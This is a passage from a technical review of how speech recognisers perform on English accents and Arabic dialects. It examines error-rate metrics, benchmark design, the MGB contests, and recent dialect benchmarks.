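Mean degradation is the average increase in error rate across pairs of systems in which the later release does worse. For example, suppose three systems, in order of release, have error rates of 10%, 30% and 20% on some accent. The second is 20 points worse than the first, and the third is 10 points worse than the first. The third is better than the second, so that pair is excluded, and the mean degradation is (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 points. If the rates on the control accent are 5%, 7% and 4%, only the second system is worse than an earlier one, so the mean degradation is 2 points.

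Mean degradation can rise when recognition improves. If the third system in the example had an error rate of 10% instead of 20%, the accent would have recovered completely, but its mean degradation would rise from 15 to 20 because the smaller of the two differences would drop out of the average. An accent with an error rate of 60% on every system has no degradation at all. If an accent's error rate is always exactly twice the control's, its mean degradation is also twice as large, even though both error rates change by the same proportion, so the measure partly reflects the gap between the accent and the control.

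| Dataset | Accent with the highest WER | Mean degradation (points) | Mean degradation of the control (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 | yes |
| L2-Arctic, picture story | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 | yes |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 | no |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 | no |
| ALLSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 | yes |
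| ALLSTAR, Declaration | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 | yes |
| ALLSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 | yes |
| ALLSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 | yes |

Nkore is a language of Uganda. To test significance, the researchers randomly resampled the error rates 1,000 times and checked how often the accent still had a higher mean degradation than the control.

Mean degradation was higher than the control's in all eight datasets and significantly so in six. Those six come from only two collections, L2-Arctic and ALLSTAR, and the datasets within each collection share speakers. Neither of the other two collections gave a significant result. On the Speech Accent Archive, mean degradation was almost equal to the control's because the first version of Whisper did unusually badly with US speakers. On OpenSLR83, Metzger and colleagues describe the Irish and Southern British patterns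 as similar, although the Irish mean is about twice as high. The sample had only 50 Irish recordings, which may be too few to establish even a difference that large. The Southern British control also had higher mean degradation than the other four accents, which include Scottish and Welsh, so the one test on native regional accents gives the hypothesis little support.

The significant result for the picture story is also doubtful. L2-Arctic has no native speaker telling the story, so one of the researchers recorded it as the only control. Drawing new samples from one person's recording cannot show how much native speakers differ from one another.

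### How much the design inflates the gaps

Picking the accent with the highest error rate and then reporting its gap makes the gap look larger than it is, because that accent's sample is likely to include some speakers whom the systems happen to transcribe poorly. If 21 accents all had the same true error rate, and chance in the choice of speakers typically moved each average by 4 points, the highest average would be, on average, 7 to 8 points above the true rate. ALLSTAR has about five speakers per background and L2-Arctic has four, so chance has a large effect. In SD-QA, the order of the Arabic varieties nearly reversed when the speakers changed. Averaging over 16 systems does not help, since they all process the same voices. It would be better to pick the accent with the highest error rate using half of the speakers and measure its gap on the other half.

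The worst accent is still worth examining. Fairness researchers often look at the worst-served group because an average can hide how badly a system serves it. Chance alone is also unlikely to explain a gap of 26 points. Because the same accent is the worst throughout, the inflation should affect the size of the gap far more than its trend.

The gaps also reflect more than accent. Someone reading in a second language may hesitate, stumble over a word or stress it in an unexpected place. Readers for the Speech Accent Archive had a minute to look through the passage and ask about unfamiliar words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In ALLSTAR, the researchers discarded a recording as a misreading only if all the systems had a WER above 100% on it, so smaller slips may have stayed in and counted as recognition errors. In OpenSLR83, the Irish speakers are all men, while half of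 the Southern British recordings come from women. Several later studies found higher error rates for men, so gender may account for some of the 9-point gap.

The 16 systems were also built for different purposes, which matters most for the largest falls in accuracy. Five of the falls that Metzger and colleagues highlight occur between the second version of Whisper and Meta's MMS, released in May 2023. The error rate for Nkore speakers rose by 45 points on one ALLSTAR sentence list and by 65 on the other. Meta designed MMS to cover more than 1,000 languages and reported that Whisper does better on some standard benchmarks. MMS's output often looks like letters guessed from the sound, such as "wit dou a doubt" for a Vietnamese speaker who said "without a doubt". Nobody who had Whisper would have switched to MMS to transcribe English, so the 65-point rise reflects the difference between two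 products rather than a change that a user experienced over time.

Metzger and colleagues answer that they are studying the field as a whole and that researchers routinely compare systems with different origins by their WER. Such comparisons can reasonably support the claim that new systems can be much worse for some accents, and that claim does not rest on MMS alone. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, released in July 2025 and built to transcribe accurately, had an error rate for Nkore speakers 6.7 points above that of the first Whisper on a sentence list, and 10.1 points above that of the second Whisper on *The Little Prince*. It transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". The study is less suited to showing whether the best available recogniser has become fairer, which would require tracking the lowest error rate on each accent at each date, or successive versions of one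 product.

### The Edinburgh corpus: conversations between friends

Almost all of Metzger and colleagues' material is read aloud, and their one unscripted dataset has 22 short recordings. Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, argue that reading can mask an accent, and they collected nearly 40 hours of conversation instead. Pairs of friends or acquaintances talked on Zoom for 20 to 60 minutes, prompted by topics such as hobbies. The speakers have 51 first languages and describe their accents in more than 40 ways. Each speaker also read aloud the passage used by the Speech Accent Archive, so researchers can compare the same person reading and talking.

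The speakers filled in a questionnaire about their languages, where they had lived and how they described their accent. A linguist then standardized the answers, for example changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English", and used speakers' history to label those who had written only "fluent". Sanabria and colleagues stress that these labels are not definitive, since accent involves identity as well as sound.

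They tested Whisper, an unnamed company's service, and two versions of wav2vec 2.0, each with several combinations of training data and language model. For each type, they reported results for the system that did best on the development set. The table compares these results with those on LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings.

| System | Edinburgh, development set (WER, %) | Edinburgh, test set (WER, %) | LibriSpeech "clean" (WER, %) | LibriSpeech "other" (WER, %) |
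|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Commercial service | 17.9 | 18.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Whisper large | 16.4 | 19.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

Sanabria and colleagues call Whisper the best performer, but the commercial service was a point better on the test set. With about 30 conversations in each set, the order of the two is uncertain. Whisper's advantage over wav2vec 2.0 is much more reliable. On LibriSpeech's clean audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 was nearly as accurate as Whisper, but it made about twice as many errors on these conversations, so a good LibriSpeech score is a poor guide to how well a system transcribes ordinary talk.

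Accent alone does not explain the rise in Whisper's error rate from 2.7% to 19.7%, because informal conversation is much harder to transcribe than audiobooks. The two speakers in each conversation also share one audio channel and sometimes talk over each other.

To isolate accent, Sanabria and colleagues compared conversations in which both speakers had the same native variety. Nine varieties qualified from the development set's 31 conversations, with an average of at most three or four conversations each. All three systems did worse on some varieties than others, but Whisper and the commercial service were more even than wav2vec 2.0. The paper is inconsistent about which varieties had the highest error rates. Its abstract lists Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English, its results section lists Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan, and its conclusion gives Jamaican and Kenyan as examples.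 Only Jamaican English appears in all three, so its high error rate is the safest finding. Nigerian English also had the highest error rate in SD-QA when Google's US model transcribed all speakers.

The company offered models for particular accents and normally selected one automatically for each conversation. When the researchers chose the model by hand, the results hardly changed. In SD-QA, the choice of Google model had affected results more.

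### What developers test on

Metzger and colleagues attribute the uneven progress to the choice of benchmarks, which they call an unofficial language policy. From the ten technical reports covering the 16 systems, they listed the datasets that developers had used to measure accuracy. The makers of seven of the 24 datasets had explicitly set out to include different accents, and 12 of the 61 evaluations used one of those seven.

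According to the paper's text, three systems had no such evaluation: Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's MMS and Omnilingual. Its table shows a fourth, Meta's SeamlessM4T. The count also leaves out OpenAI's test of Whisper on CORAAL, a set of interviews with speakers of African American English. Including it would raise the total only slightly, to 13 of 61.

If anything, 12 overstates how much developers learn about accents. Common Voice is included in the count when a developer reports a separate English score, but its most common accent by far is Mainstream US English, so a system can average well on it while failing on rarer accents. Meta scored MMS on all of Common Voice, where English is one of many languages and accented English is a small part of the English data. Another dataset, VoxPopuli, includes 29 hours of non-native English among 1,800 hours of transcribed speech. None of the ten reports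 used the Edinburgh corpus, although most came out after it.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Many developers also compare their systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, launched in September 2023 by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It ranks recognisers by average WER across public test datasets. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which introduces tests for African-accented English, notes that North American and British speech dominates these datasets. Canary-Qwen averaged a WER of about 5% on the leaderboard despite its trouble with Nkore speakers.

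In May 2026 Hugging Face added 11 private datasets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. Private recordings make it harder to raise a score without improving the system, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Appen (2026) lists its usual forms, such as training on the public test recordings or on data chosen to resemble them. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) gives the make-up of the new recordings:

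| Accent | Read speech (hours) | Conversation (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.88 | 12.11 |
| British | 2.43 | 5.96 |
| Indian | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Canadian | 1.53 | |
| Australian | 1.42 | |

The leaderboard shows one average for the American datasets and one for all the others. It omits scores for individual datasets to prevent developers from tuning a system to one accent or supplier. Outsiders therefore cannot see how well a recogniser handles Indian speakers, because their results are averaged with those of British, Canadian and Australian speakers.

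The two averages are also hard to compare because three of the five American datasets are conversations, but only two of the six others are. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 5% on read speech and 15% on conversation, whatever the accent. Its American average would be (2 × 5 + 3 × 15) / 5 = 11%, and its average for the other accents (4 × 5 + 2 × 15) / 6 = 8.3%. It would appear to favour non-American speakers by almost three points, despite having no accent gap. The same effect would hide a real gap of that size against them. Comparing accents separately on read speech and on conversation would solve the problem, but it would require the separate scores.

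The leaderboard added two more accents on 6 November 2026, as Bezzam, Mo and Otani (2026) announced in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. Hugging Face worked on them with Liva AI, which supplies voice and video recordings to AI developers. Nigerian English is a sensible choice, given its high error rates in SD-QA and the Edinburgh corpus. Egyptian English extends the list to people whose first language is usually Arabic.

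After the May announcement, the researcher Wei Chu commented that Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training datasets to developers of speech recognisers, so a developer who buys from them could have an advantage on the companies' test recordings. Hugging Face had asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients, but acknowledged that similar data could still help. The leaderboard's default ranking therefore leaves out the private datasets, so a developer can top it without doing well on them.

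## Regional accents in formal Arabic, and two contests on Egyptian and Moroccan speech

In the early Arabic tests, as in some of the English ones, everyone read a prepared text aloud. The text was in Modern Standard Arabic, so these tests measured only the effect of regional accent. Two contests, in 2017 and 2019, instead tested recognisers on everyday Egyptian and Moroccan speech. Because the dialects have no official spelling, the organisers first had to decide what counted as an error. Error rates were much higher than in the earlier tests.

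### Six regions of Algeria

Droua-Hamdani, Selouani and Boudraa (2012), in *Speaker-independent ASR for Modern Standard Arabic*, built a recogniser from recordings of Algerians reading MSA sentences. The recordings come from ALGASD, a collection covering 300 speakers from 11 regions. Its makers wrote 200 sentences that contain all the sounds of MSA in roughly their usual proportions. They recruited speakers in proportion to each region's population, so most speakers live in the north. The study used six of the regions, with 118 speakers for training and 49 others for testing.

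The study reports accuracy instead of WER. The "correct" rate is the share of reference words that the recogniser got right, and it ignores words that the recogniser inserted. Accuracy counts those too:

accuracy = (N − S − D − I) / N = 1 − WER

Speakers from El-Oued, for example, read 47 words. The recogniser substituted eight, deleted one and inserted two. It got 80.9% of the words correct, but its accuracy, which also counts insertions as errors, was 76.6%, or a WER of 23.4%.

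| Region | Part of Algeria | Test speakers | Words | Errors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algiers | north | 24 | 212 | 13 | 93.9 |
| Tizi-Ouzou | north | 10 | 98 | 2 | 98.0 |
| Jijel | north | 4 | 35 | 0 | 100 |
| Bechar | south | 2 | 23 | 5 | 78.3 |
| El-Oued | south | 5 | 47 | 11 | 76.6 |
| Ghardaia | south | 4 | 43 | 12 | 72.1 |

The published accuracy for Ghardaia is 67.4%, which later summary tables repeat, but the study's own error counts of eleven substitutions and one insertion in 43 words give 72.1%. The published figure would require 14 errors instead of 12. The study's total of five insertions across all regions agrees with the count of 12.

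These samples are too small to rank the six regions. Jijel's perfect score comes from four people who read 35 words between them. Even if every word were an independent test, a recogniser with a true error rate of 8% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 35 right, so it could easily be no more accurate for Jijel than for Algiers. In the south, one more error in Bechar's 23 words would have put it below El-Oued.

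The difference between north and south is larger. Adding up the errors gives a WER of 4.3% for the three northern regions (15 errors in 345 words) and 24.8% for the three southern ones (28 in 113). But according to Droua-Hamdani and colleagues' breakdown by gender, the southern errors come from only four of the 11 southern speakers, and the northern errors from eight of 38. If those four southern speakers read hesitantly or sat too far from the microphone, that could explain the result without any effect of accent.

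Training data may also have contributed, since southerners supplied only 98 of the 434 training recordings. Droua-Hamdani and colleagues answer this by comparing Jijel with El-Oued. The recogniser was trained on 45 recordings from each, yet made no errors on speakers from Jijel and 11 on those from El-Oued. The argument is reasonable, but Jijel's speakers may also have benefited from the 291 recordings from the other two northern regions if their accents are similar. The researchers suspect that southerners pronounce certain sounds differently but did not identify which ones. *Effect of characteristics of speakers on MSA ASR performance* (Droua-Hamdani, Sellouani and Boudraa, 2013), a follow-up on gender and the north–south difference, again found that the error rate varied significantly between localities.

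### Eleven countries, and a larger sample from television

*The Effects of Speakers' Gender, Age, and Region on Overall Performance* (Abushariah and Sawalha, 2013) compared speakers from 11 Arab countries, grouped into the Levant, the Gulf and Africa. Twenty men and twenty women recorded 415 MSA sentences, 367 for training and 48 for testing.

The recogniser's word error rate was 6.14% when familiar speakers read new sentences, 1.81% when new speakers read familiar sentences, and 6.39% when both were new. New sentences therefore caused far more errors than new speakers, which matters when interpreting results from any small recogniser trained on a fixed list of sentences.

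Women had a lower WER than men, 5.29% against 7.48% when both speakers and sentences were new. Abushariah and Sawalha attribute this to women's louder and higher voices, but they measured loudness and pitch on only one sentence per speaker. They also report better results for speakers under 30 than for older ones, and for speakers from the Levant than for those from the Gulf and Africa. They believe dialect influenced how the African speakers, especially the Sudanese and Egyptians, read MSA. They give no figures for age or region, and their 40 speakers from 11 countries average fewer than four per country, so the regional finding is little more than an observation.

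For a 2020 experiment, researchers took a larger sample from television, about 147 hours of Arabic news and discussion programmes, mostly in MSA with some dialect. Three people labelled each speaker's accent as Gulf, Iraqi, Egyptian, Levantine or Maghrebi, and the researchers kept the 89 hours on which all three agreed. They trained a separate recogniser for each accent and gender, except Maghrebi women, because there were too few of them. On average, the recognisers had a WER of 23.4% on the accent they were trained on and 30.9% on the others.

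Each of these specialised recognisers also had a lower WER than one trained on all five accents together, although the mixed one had about five times as much training data. The average WER was 25.8% with the specialised recognisers and 28.7% with the mixed one for men, and 20.1% and 22% for women. The improvement was largest for Maghrebi men, at about five points, and was under one point for Levantine speakers.

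This is better evidence than the readings were that accent matters even in largely formal speech, though it is weaker evidence about which accents are hard to recognise. Levantine speakers had the lowest WER, at 16.5%, and Maghrebi speakers the highest, at about 37% even with their own recogniser. But many of the Levantine speakers were trained broadcasters in quiet studios, and news presenters generally try to hide their regional accent. The Maghrebi group combined speakers from Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and Libya, who do not share one accent. The labels were also hard to assign, which suggests that the groups overlap.

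### From Al Jazeera to YouTube

The Multi-Genre Broadcast (MGB) challenges are contests in which research teams train recognisers on the same data and the organisers score them on the same recordings. *The MGB-2 Challenge* (Ali, Bell and colleagues, 2016) describes the first one in Arabic. It used 1,200 hours of Al Jazeera television programmes broadcast between 2005 and 2015, and more than 70% of the speech is MSA. Eight teams entered the transcription task. The best system, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, had a WER of 14.7%.

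Even for mostly formal speech, the scoring rules mattered. The organisers scored every system in four ways. The winner had a WER of 21.1% against the original transcripts, which included punctuation and vowel marks. Removing those marks lowered it to 15.0%. Accepting different ways of writing numbers and some common words gave the official 14.7%, and ignoring variation in three often confused letters gave 14.1%. The seven-point gap between the strictest and most lenient rules was twice the gap between the official rates of the first and fourth teams (the fourth had 18.2%). These figures exclude passages where people talked over each other; including them raised the winner's official rate to 17.3%.

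For MGB-3, described in *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild*, Ali, Vogel and Renals (2017) moved the contest to dialect. They selected 80 Egyptian YouTube videos in seven genres (comedy, cooking, family, fashion, drama, sports and science talks) and took the first 12 minutes of each, about 16 hours in all. Four people transcribed each clip. They had no strict spelling rules and could write the words as they thought correct.

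Each team also had to run its system on the MGB-2 test recordings, so the contest compares the same teams on formal and Egyptian Arabic. The Egyptian rates in the table are averages over the four transcripts.

| Team | Mostly formal Al Jazeera speech (WER, %) | Egyptian YouTube speech (average WER, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Aalto University | 13.2 | 37.5 |
| NDSC-THUEE | 14.5 | 40.8 |
| Johns Hopkins University | 16.0 | 40.7 |
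| MIT | 17.5 | 44.9 |
| Brno University of Technology | 24.7 | 53.4 |
| RDI and Cairo University | 16.0 | 62.7 |

The winner, Aalto University in Finland, combined more than 30 recognisers and still had nearly three times the error rate on Egyptian speech that it had on Al Jazeera. RDI and Cairo University did as well as Johns Hopkins on Al Jazeera, but their error rate on the Egyptian videos was 22 points higher. They concentrated on the broadcast task and were the only team that did not adapt their system with the organisers' Egyptian recordings, which totalled less than five hours. A few hours of dialect recordings apparently made a large difference, although the two teams' systems also differed in other ways.

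The two test sets differ in more than dialect. Amateur videos have worse sound than television studio recordings. Aalto's average WER also varied by genre, from 28.7% for drama to 51.4% for comedy, a gap almost as large as the 24 points between Al Jazeera and YouTube. Neither contest tested formal Arabic on YouTube or Egyptian Arabic in a studio, which would have separated dialect from recording conditions.

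Two years later, Ali, Shon and colleagues (2019), in *The MGB-5 Challenge*, held a similar contest for Moroccan Arabic. Four Moroccans transcribed about 12 minutes from each of 93 videos in the same seven genres. More than 25 teams registered, but only three submitted systems. RDI and Cairo University won with an average WER of 59.4%. They trained their system on the Al Jazeera recordings, adapted it to the Moroccan ones and added untranscribed Moroccan audio. Adding that audio lowered the error rate by more than two points. The contest's baseline, trained only on the 10 hours of Moroccan training data, had a WER of 67.1%. Results by genre ranged from 49.9% for fashion to 74.2% for comedy, but the test set has only 14 videos, or 1.4 hours, so each genre's result depends on one to three videos.

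### Why one transcript is not enough

The average WER of 59.4% is high, but the four Moroccan transcribers also differed from one another on about 45% of the words. Ali and colleagues scored each transcript against the others, as if it were a recogniser's output, and got rates between 44% and 49%. Ignoring the three confusable letters reduced these rates by only one or two points. The transcribers disagreed on about 17% of characters, so many of the words they wrote differently were still similar.

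Disagreement between transcribers of the Egyptian videos averaged 17% before the letters were normalised and 13% afterwards. After normalisation, individual pairs of transcribers ranged from 7% to 17%. The figures for both dialects differ slightly from the 15% and 40% in *Connecting Arabs*. For English broadcast news, the MGB-5 organisers cite a disagreement of about 3%, which is why a single reference transcript works well enough there.

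When there is only one transcript to compare against, a recogniser's word is counted as an error if the transcriber spelled it differently. The MGB-3 and MGB-5 organisers therefore also calculated a multi-reference WER, which counts a word as correct if it appears in the same form in any of the transcripts.

Take the Egyptian phrase *itfaddal ishrab mayya*, "go ahead, drink some water". Written without its short vowels, the phrase comes out letter by letter as something like "atfdl ashrb myh". The first word also has a spelling without the initial "a", as in formal Arabic, and some people write "water" with an extra "a" in the middle. Suppose two transcribers and a recogniser wrote the following:

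| Text | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber A | atfdl | ashrb | myh |
| Transcriber B | tfdl | ashrb | mayh |
| Recogniser | atfdl | ashrb | mayh |

- **Against transcriber A**, the recogniser has one substitution, "mayh" for "myh". The WER is 1/3, or 33%.
- **Against transcriber B**, it also has one substitution, "atfdl" for "tfdl", so the WER is again 33%, and so is the average.
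- **Against both together**, every word is in at least one transcript in the same position, so the multi-reference WER is 0%.

The recogniser got every word right, but only the last score reflects that. If the two transcribers' versions were scored against each other, the WER would be 67%, worse than the recogniser's score against either of them. If the recogniser had written "ashrf" for "ashrb", a real mistake, the average WER would rise to 67% and the multi-reference WER to 33%.

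The measure changes the comparison between the two dialects considerably:

| Test | Best system, average WER (%) | Best system, multi-reference WER (%) | Transcriber disagreement after normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGB-3, Egyptian | 37.5 | 29.3 | about 13 |
| MGB-5, Moroccan | 59.4 | 37.6 | about 45 |

The best Moroccan result is 22 points worse than the best Egyptian one by average WER, but 8 points worse by multi-reference WER. Well over half of the apparent extra difficulty of Moroccan Arabic in these contests therefore comes from how people write it. The choice of measure has much less effect on comparisons between systems. In MGB-3, the six teams finish in the same order by either measure, except that second and third place, which are very close, swap.

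Multi-reference WER counts transcribers' mistakes as correct along with legitimate spellings. The more the transcribers disagree, the more variants of both kinds it counts as correct, which may make the Moroccan results look better than they are. Adding a fifth transcript can lower the rate but not raise it, so a multi-reference rate from one test is not comparable with an ordinary WER from another. Paying four people to transcribe each clip is also expensive.

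Published comparisons mix ordinary and multi-reference word error rates (WERs). In *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human*, Hussein, Watanabe and Ali (2021) reported that a newer kind of recogniser had a WER of 12.5% on the Al Jazeera test set, 27.5% on the Egyptian set and 33.8% on the Moroccan set. The last two are almost certainly multi-reference rates, because a system could hardly average 33.8% against transcribers who disagree with each other on 45% of the words. *Connecting Arabs* lists all three together as error rates, which makes the dialects look closer to formal Arabic than ordinary scoring would.

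### Fixing the spelling, or scoring the meaning

Researchers can agree on one spelling for each dialect word instead of accepting every variant. The CODA guidelines (short for "conventional orthography for dialectal Arabic") set these spellings in Arabic letters. If a word has a close relative in MSA, they generally keep the MSA consonants even when the dialect pronounces them differently. Egyptians in Cairo say *alb* for "heart", with a catch in the throat where MSA has a "q", and CODA keeps the "q" in writing. Trained transcribers who follow the guidelines should therefore disagree much less than the Moroccans in MGB-5, who had no spelling rules.

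But hardly anyone outside research writes this way. A recogniser trained on subtitles and social media will produce the spellings common there, and scoring it against a CODA transcript would count those spellings as errors unless software first converted the output to CODA, which introduces mistakes of its own. Researchers also have to extend the rules to each new dialect and train the transcribers, and speakers may not see the result as the natural way to write their dialect.

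Sahyoun and Shehata (2023), in *AraDiaWER*, kept ordinary transcripts and changed the score. Their metric divides the WER by the sum of two similarity scores:

AraDiaWER = WER / (semantic score + syntactic score)

For the semantic score, a language model turns the reference and the recogniser's output into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the similarity of the two lists. For the syntactic score, another model labels each word with its part of speech, its dictionary form and any attached prefixes or pronouns, and a program compares the labels. Each score is at most 1, and Sahyoun and Shehata require both to be above 0.5. Their sum lies between 1 and 2, so the metric gives a result between half the WER and the full WER.

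Because of that range, AraDiaWER could not fall below half of 33%, or about 17%, in the "drink some water" example, even though the recogniser made no real mistake. Multi-reference WER gives 0%. Sahyoun and Shehata report that AraDiaWER "brings an average improvement" of 18.65% in error rate over WER. But AraDiaWER is lower by construction, so a lower score alone is not an improvement in recognition or measurement. It would be a better measure if it matched people's judgements more closely, which they did not test.

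On the adaptation recordings from MGB-3, Aalto's system had a WER of 40.0% and an AraDiaWER of 26.8%. Its average scores were 0.925 for meaning and 0.863 for syntax. Dividing 40.0% by their sum gives 22.4%, which is lower than the reported figure, perhaps because Sahyoun and Shehata calculated the metric for each recording before averaging. Averaged over all their tests, the metric ranked six systems in the same order as WER, except that HuBERT moved ahead of an older system. They tested only Egyptian Arabic and acknowledge that the metric depends on the quality of the language models it uses. The model they used for meaning was built mainly for English, and they list multilingual models as future work.

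### How closely people agree

Hussein and colleagues also compared a recogniser with human transcribers. They collected three hours of Al Jazeera interviews, discussions and field reports from the summer of 2020, about 10% of it in dialect. Two linguists transcribed it independently, and a senior transcriber checked their work. Three educated native speakers without linguistic training also transcribed it. None of them knew about the experiment. They could listen as often as they liked, and typically listened to each sentence two to four times.

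The two linguists disagreed on 10% to 13% of the words. Hussein and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dialect passages. One difference they list is the phrase for "go ahead", written with and without its first letter, as in the example above. But the most frequent difference, with 11 cases, was in formal Arabic, between *innahu* and *annahu*, two forms of "that he" or "that it" that native speakers often confuse.

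The native speakers' transcripts differed much more from the linguists'. Ignoring the three confusable letters reduced the disagreement by up to 18 points, or almost half, so many of the differences were ordinary spelling mistakes. Being a native speaker is evidently not enough to produce a consistent reference transcript.

Hussein and colleagues conclude that people are still considerably better than the machine, but their figures support this only for trained linguists. They calculated how much more a transcriber disagreed with the linguists than the linguists disagreed with each other. In the raw transcripts, the gap was 3.5 points for their best recogniser and 13.1 points for the native speakers. After normalisation, the gaps were 4.7 and 5.4 points, so the recogniser was still closer to the linguists, but only slightly.

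The recogniser and the linguists also made similar kinds of mistake, often leaving out or adding short words such as "in", "that" and "yes". The recogniser made more errors than the linguists on rare words such as names. It also confused words that sound the same, such as the words for "lawsuit" and "invitation", which differ only in their last letter.

These results apply much more to formal Arabic than to dialect. About 18 minutes of the three hours, or ten per cent, is dialect, and it is split among Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine and North African speakers. That is too little to measure how well people agree on any one dialect. The MGB transcripts are better evidence for this, and they show that agreement differs greatly between dialects.

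## Current systems on Arabic dialects

The contests on Egyptian and Moroccan speech tested one dialect each. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks that cover eight or more varieties, and in autumn 2026 two companies compared the newest commercial recognisers on dialect speech. The best systems now have error rates of about 3% to 10% on formal Arabic, but their rates on dialects are usually several times higher. The hardest dialects differ from one benchmark to another.

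### Eight dialects from television drama

Talafha, Kadaoui and colleagues (2024) collected 48 hours of speech for *Casablanca* from Algerian, Egyptian, Jordanian, Mauritanian, Moroccan, Palestinian, Emirati and Yemeni television series on YouTube. Twenty-seven annotators, including at least two from different regions of each country, picked out clear passages with a single speaker and transcribed them. They spelled words as they would in daily life and checked one another's transcripts. The speech is scripted, but in dialect, so this test includes the local words and grammar that readings of MSA leave out.

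The researchers kept one hour of recordings per country for testing and ran four multilingual recognisers on it. Whisper large-v3 had the lowest average word error rate, at 63.0%, ranging from 39.7% for Jordan to 85.7% for Mauritania. They also further trained Whisper large-v2, the previous version, on the Egyptian and Moroccan recordings from the MGB contests.

| Test speech | Whisper large-v2 (WER, %) | After training on Egyptian (WER, %) | After training on Moroccan (WER, %) |
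|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 41.1 | 46.5 | 64.9 |
| Palestine | 48.6 | 54.1 | 69.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 52.0 | 56.6 | 70.4 |
| Egypt | 52.4 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Yemen | 60.7 | 65.0 | 75.1 |
| Algeria | 80.5 | 86.8 | 74.4 |
| Morocco | 84.5 | 84.9 | 61.6 |
| Mauritania | 85.7 | 87.1 | 89.9 |

Training on Moroccan speech lowered the error rate by 23 points for Morocco and 6 for neighbouring Algeria, but raised it by more than 20 for Egypt and Jordan. Training on Egyptian speech helped only with Egyptian, and only by three points. A third version, trained on the 1,200 hours of mostly formal Al Jazeera broadcasts from MGB-2, had an average error rate of 98.4%, compared with 63.2% for the original model. Talafha and colleagues attribute this to the studio sound and to subjects such as politics and economics, which are far from everyday talk. Training on Casablanca's own recordings worked much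 better, cutting Whisper large-v3's error rate on Algerian speech from 84.1% to 57.9%.

Code-switching also makes speech from the Maghreb harder to recognize. The annotators found 1,454 segments that mix Arabic with French or English, and four-fifths of them come from Algeria and Morocco. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of about 90% on these segments when it detected the language itself, and more than 100% when the researchers set it to Arabic or English. It tended to translate the speech instead of transcribing it when set to English.

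NADI, a series of contests on Arabic dialects, had its first speech contest in 2025, with a track for recognition across dialects. Its data covered eight dialects and about 20 hours, according to *ALMIEYAR* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026). One entrant, the developer of a recogniser called Munsit, trained it first on speech with automatic transcripts and then on speech with human transcripts, a common way to deal with the shortage of dialect transcripts.

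### Fourteen dialects and error rates above 100%

Sullivan and colleagues used the 31 datasets in Arab Voices to build a test of MSA and 14 dialects, with about an hour of speech for most. They ran 14 open models on it without further training. Five have only an encoder, three pair an encoder with a decoder, as Whisper does, and six pass the audio to a large language model.

| Variety | Lowest WER (%) | Highest WER (%) | Main source of the test speech |
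|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 10.2 | 38.9 | captioned YouTube videos |
| Levantine | 23.5 | 51.8 | captioned YouTube videos |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 28.8 | 125.2 | conversations |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 34.6 | 188.3 | conversations |
| Egyptian | 34.8 | 74.3 | MGB-3 |
| Sudanese | 36.0 | 74.8 | |
| Najdi (Saudi Arabia) | 46.9 | 173.4 | Saudi television |
| Hijazi (Saudi Arabia) | 53.5 | 191.2 | Saudi television |
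| Gulf | 53.7 | 213.9 | telephone calls |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71.2 | 271.3 | telephone calls |
| Tunisian | 74.3 | 247.4 | mixed |
| North Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 75.5 | 367.7 | telephone calls |
| Algerian | 78.0 | 175.3 | Casablanca |
| Moroccan | 79.7 | 164.2 | MGB-5 |
| Hassaniya (Mauritania) | 83.2 | 205.0 | Casablanca |

The lowest error rate on the two Yemeni dialects is about three times the lowest on MSA, and on the two Iraqi dialects it is about seven times. Sound quality and formality contribute to these differences, along with dialect. The Iraqi test consists mostly of phone calls, which have poorer sound. Sullivan and colleagues also used a program to estimate how dialectal the transcripts were, and the Iraqi calls scored high, while the Yemeni conversations scored much closer to MSA. Some of the 40-point difference between Yemeni and Iraqi speech is therefore due to the Yemeni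 conversations being fairly formal and the Iraqi calls very informal.

Inserted words account for the scores above 100%. A WER of 367.7% means the model inserted at least 268 words for every 100 that people said. A decoder keeps producing text until it outputs a stop signal, and if the audio gives it little information, it can fail to stop, often repeating itself. Whisper large-v3-turbo, a smaller and faster version of Whisper large-v3, has the highest error rate in ten of the fifteen rows. Encoder-only models assign a letter, or nothing, to each short slice of audio, so their text cannot continue after the audio ends. Their only score above 100% is 113.8%, on Moroccan.

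A few runaway transcripts can dominate an average, so a WER of 200% does not mean that every transcript is useless. Runaway transcripts can also distort the CER. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 59.1% on Sanaani but a CER of 1,071%, probably because it produced long strings of letters without spaces. WER counts such a string as one wrong word, while CER counts every letter.

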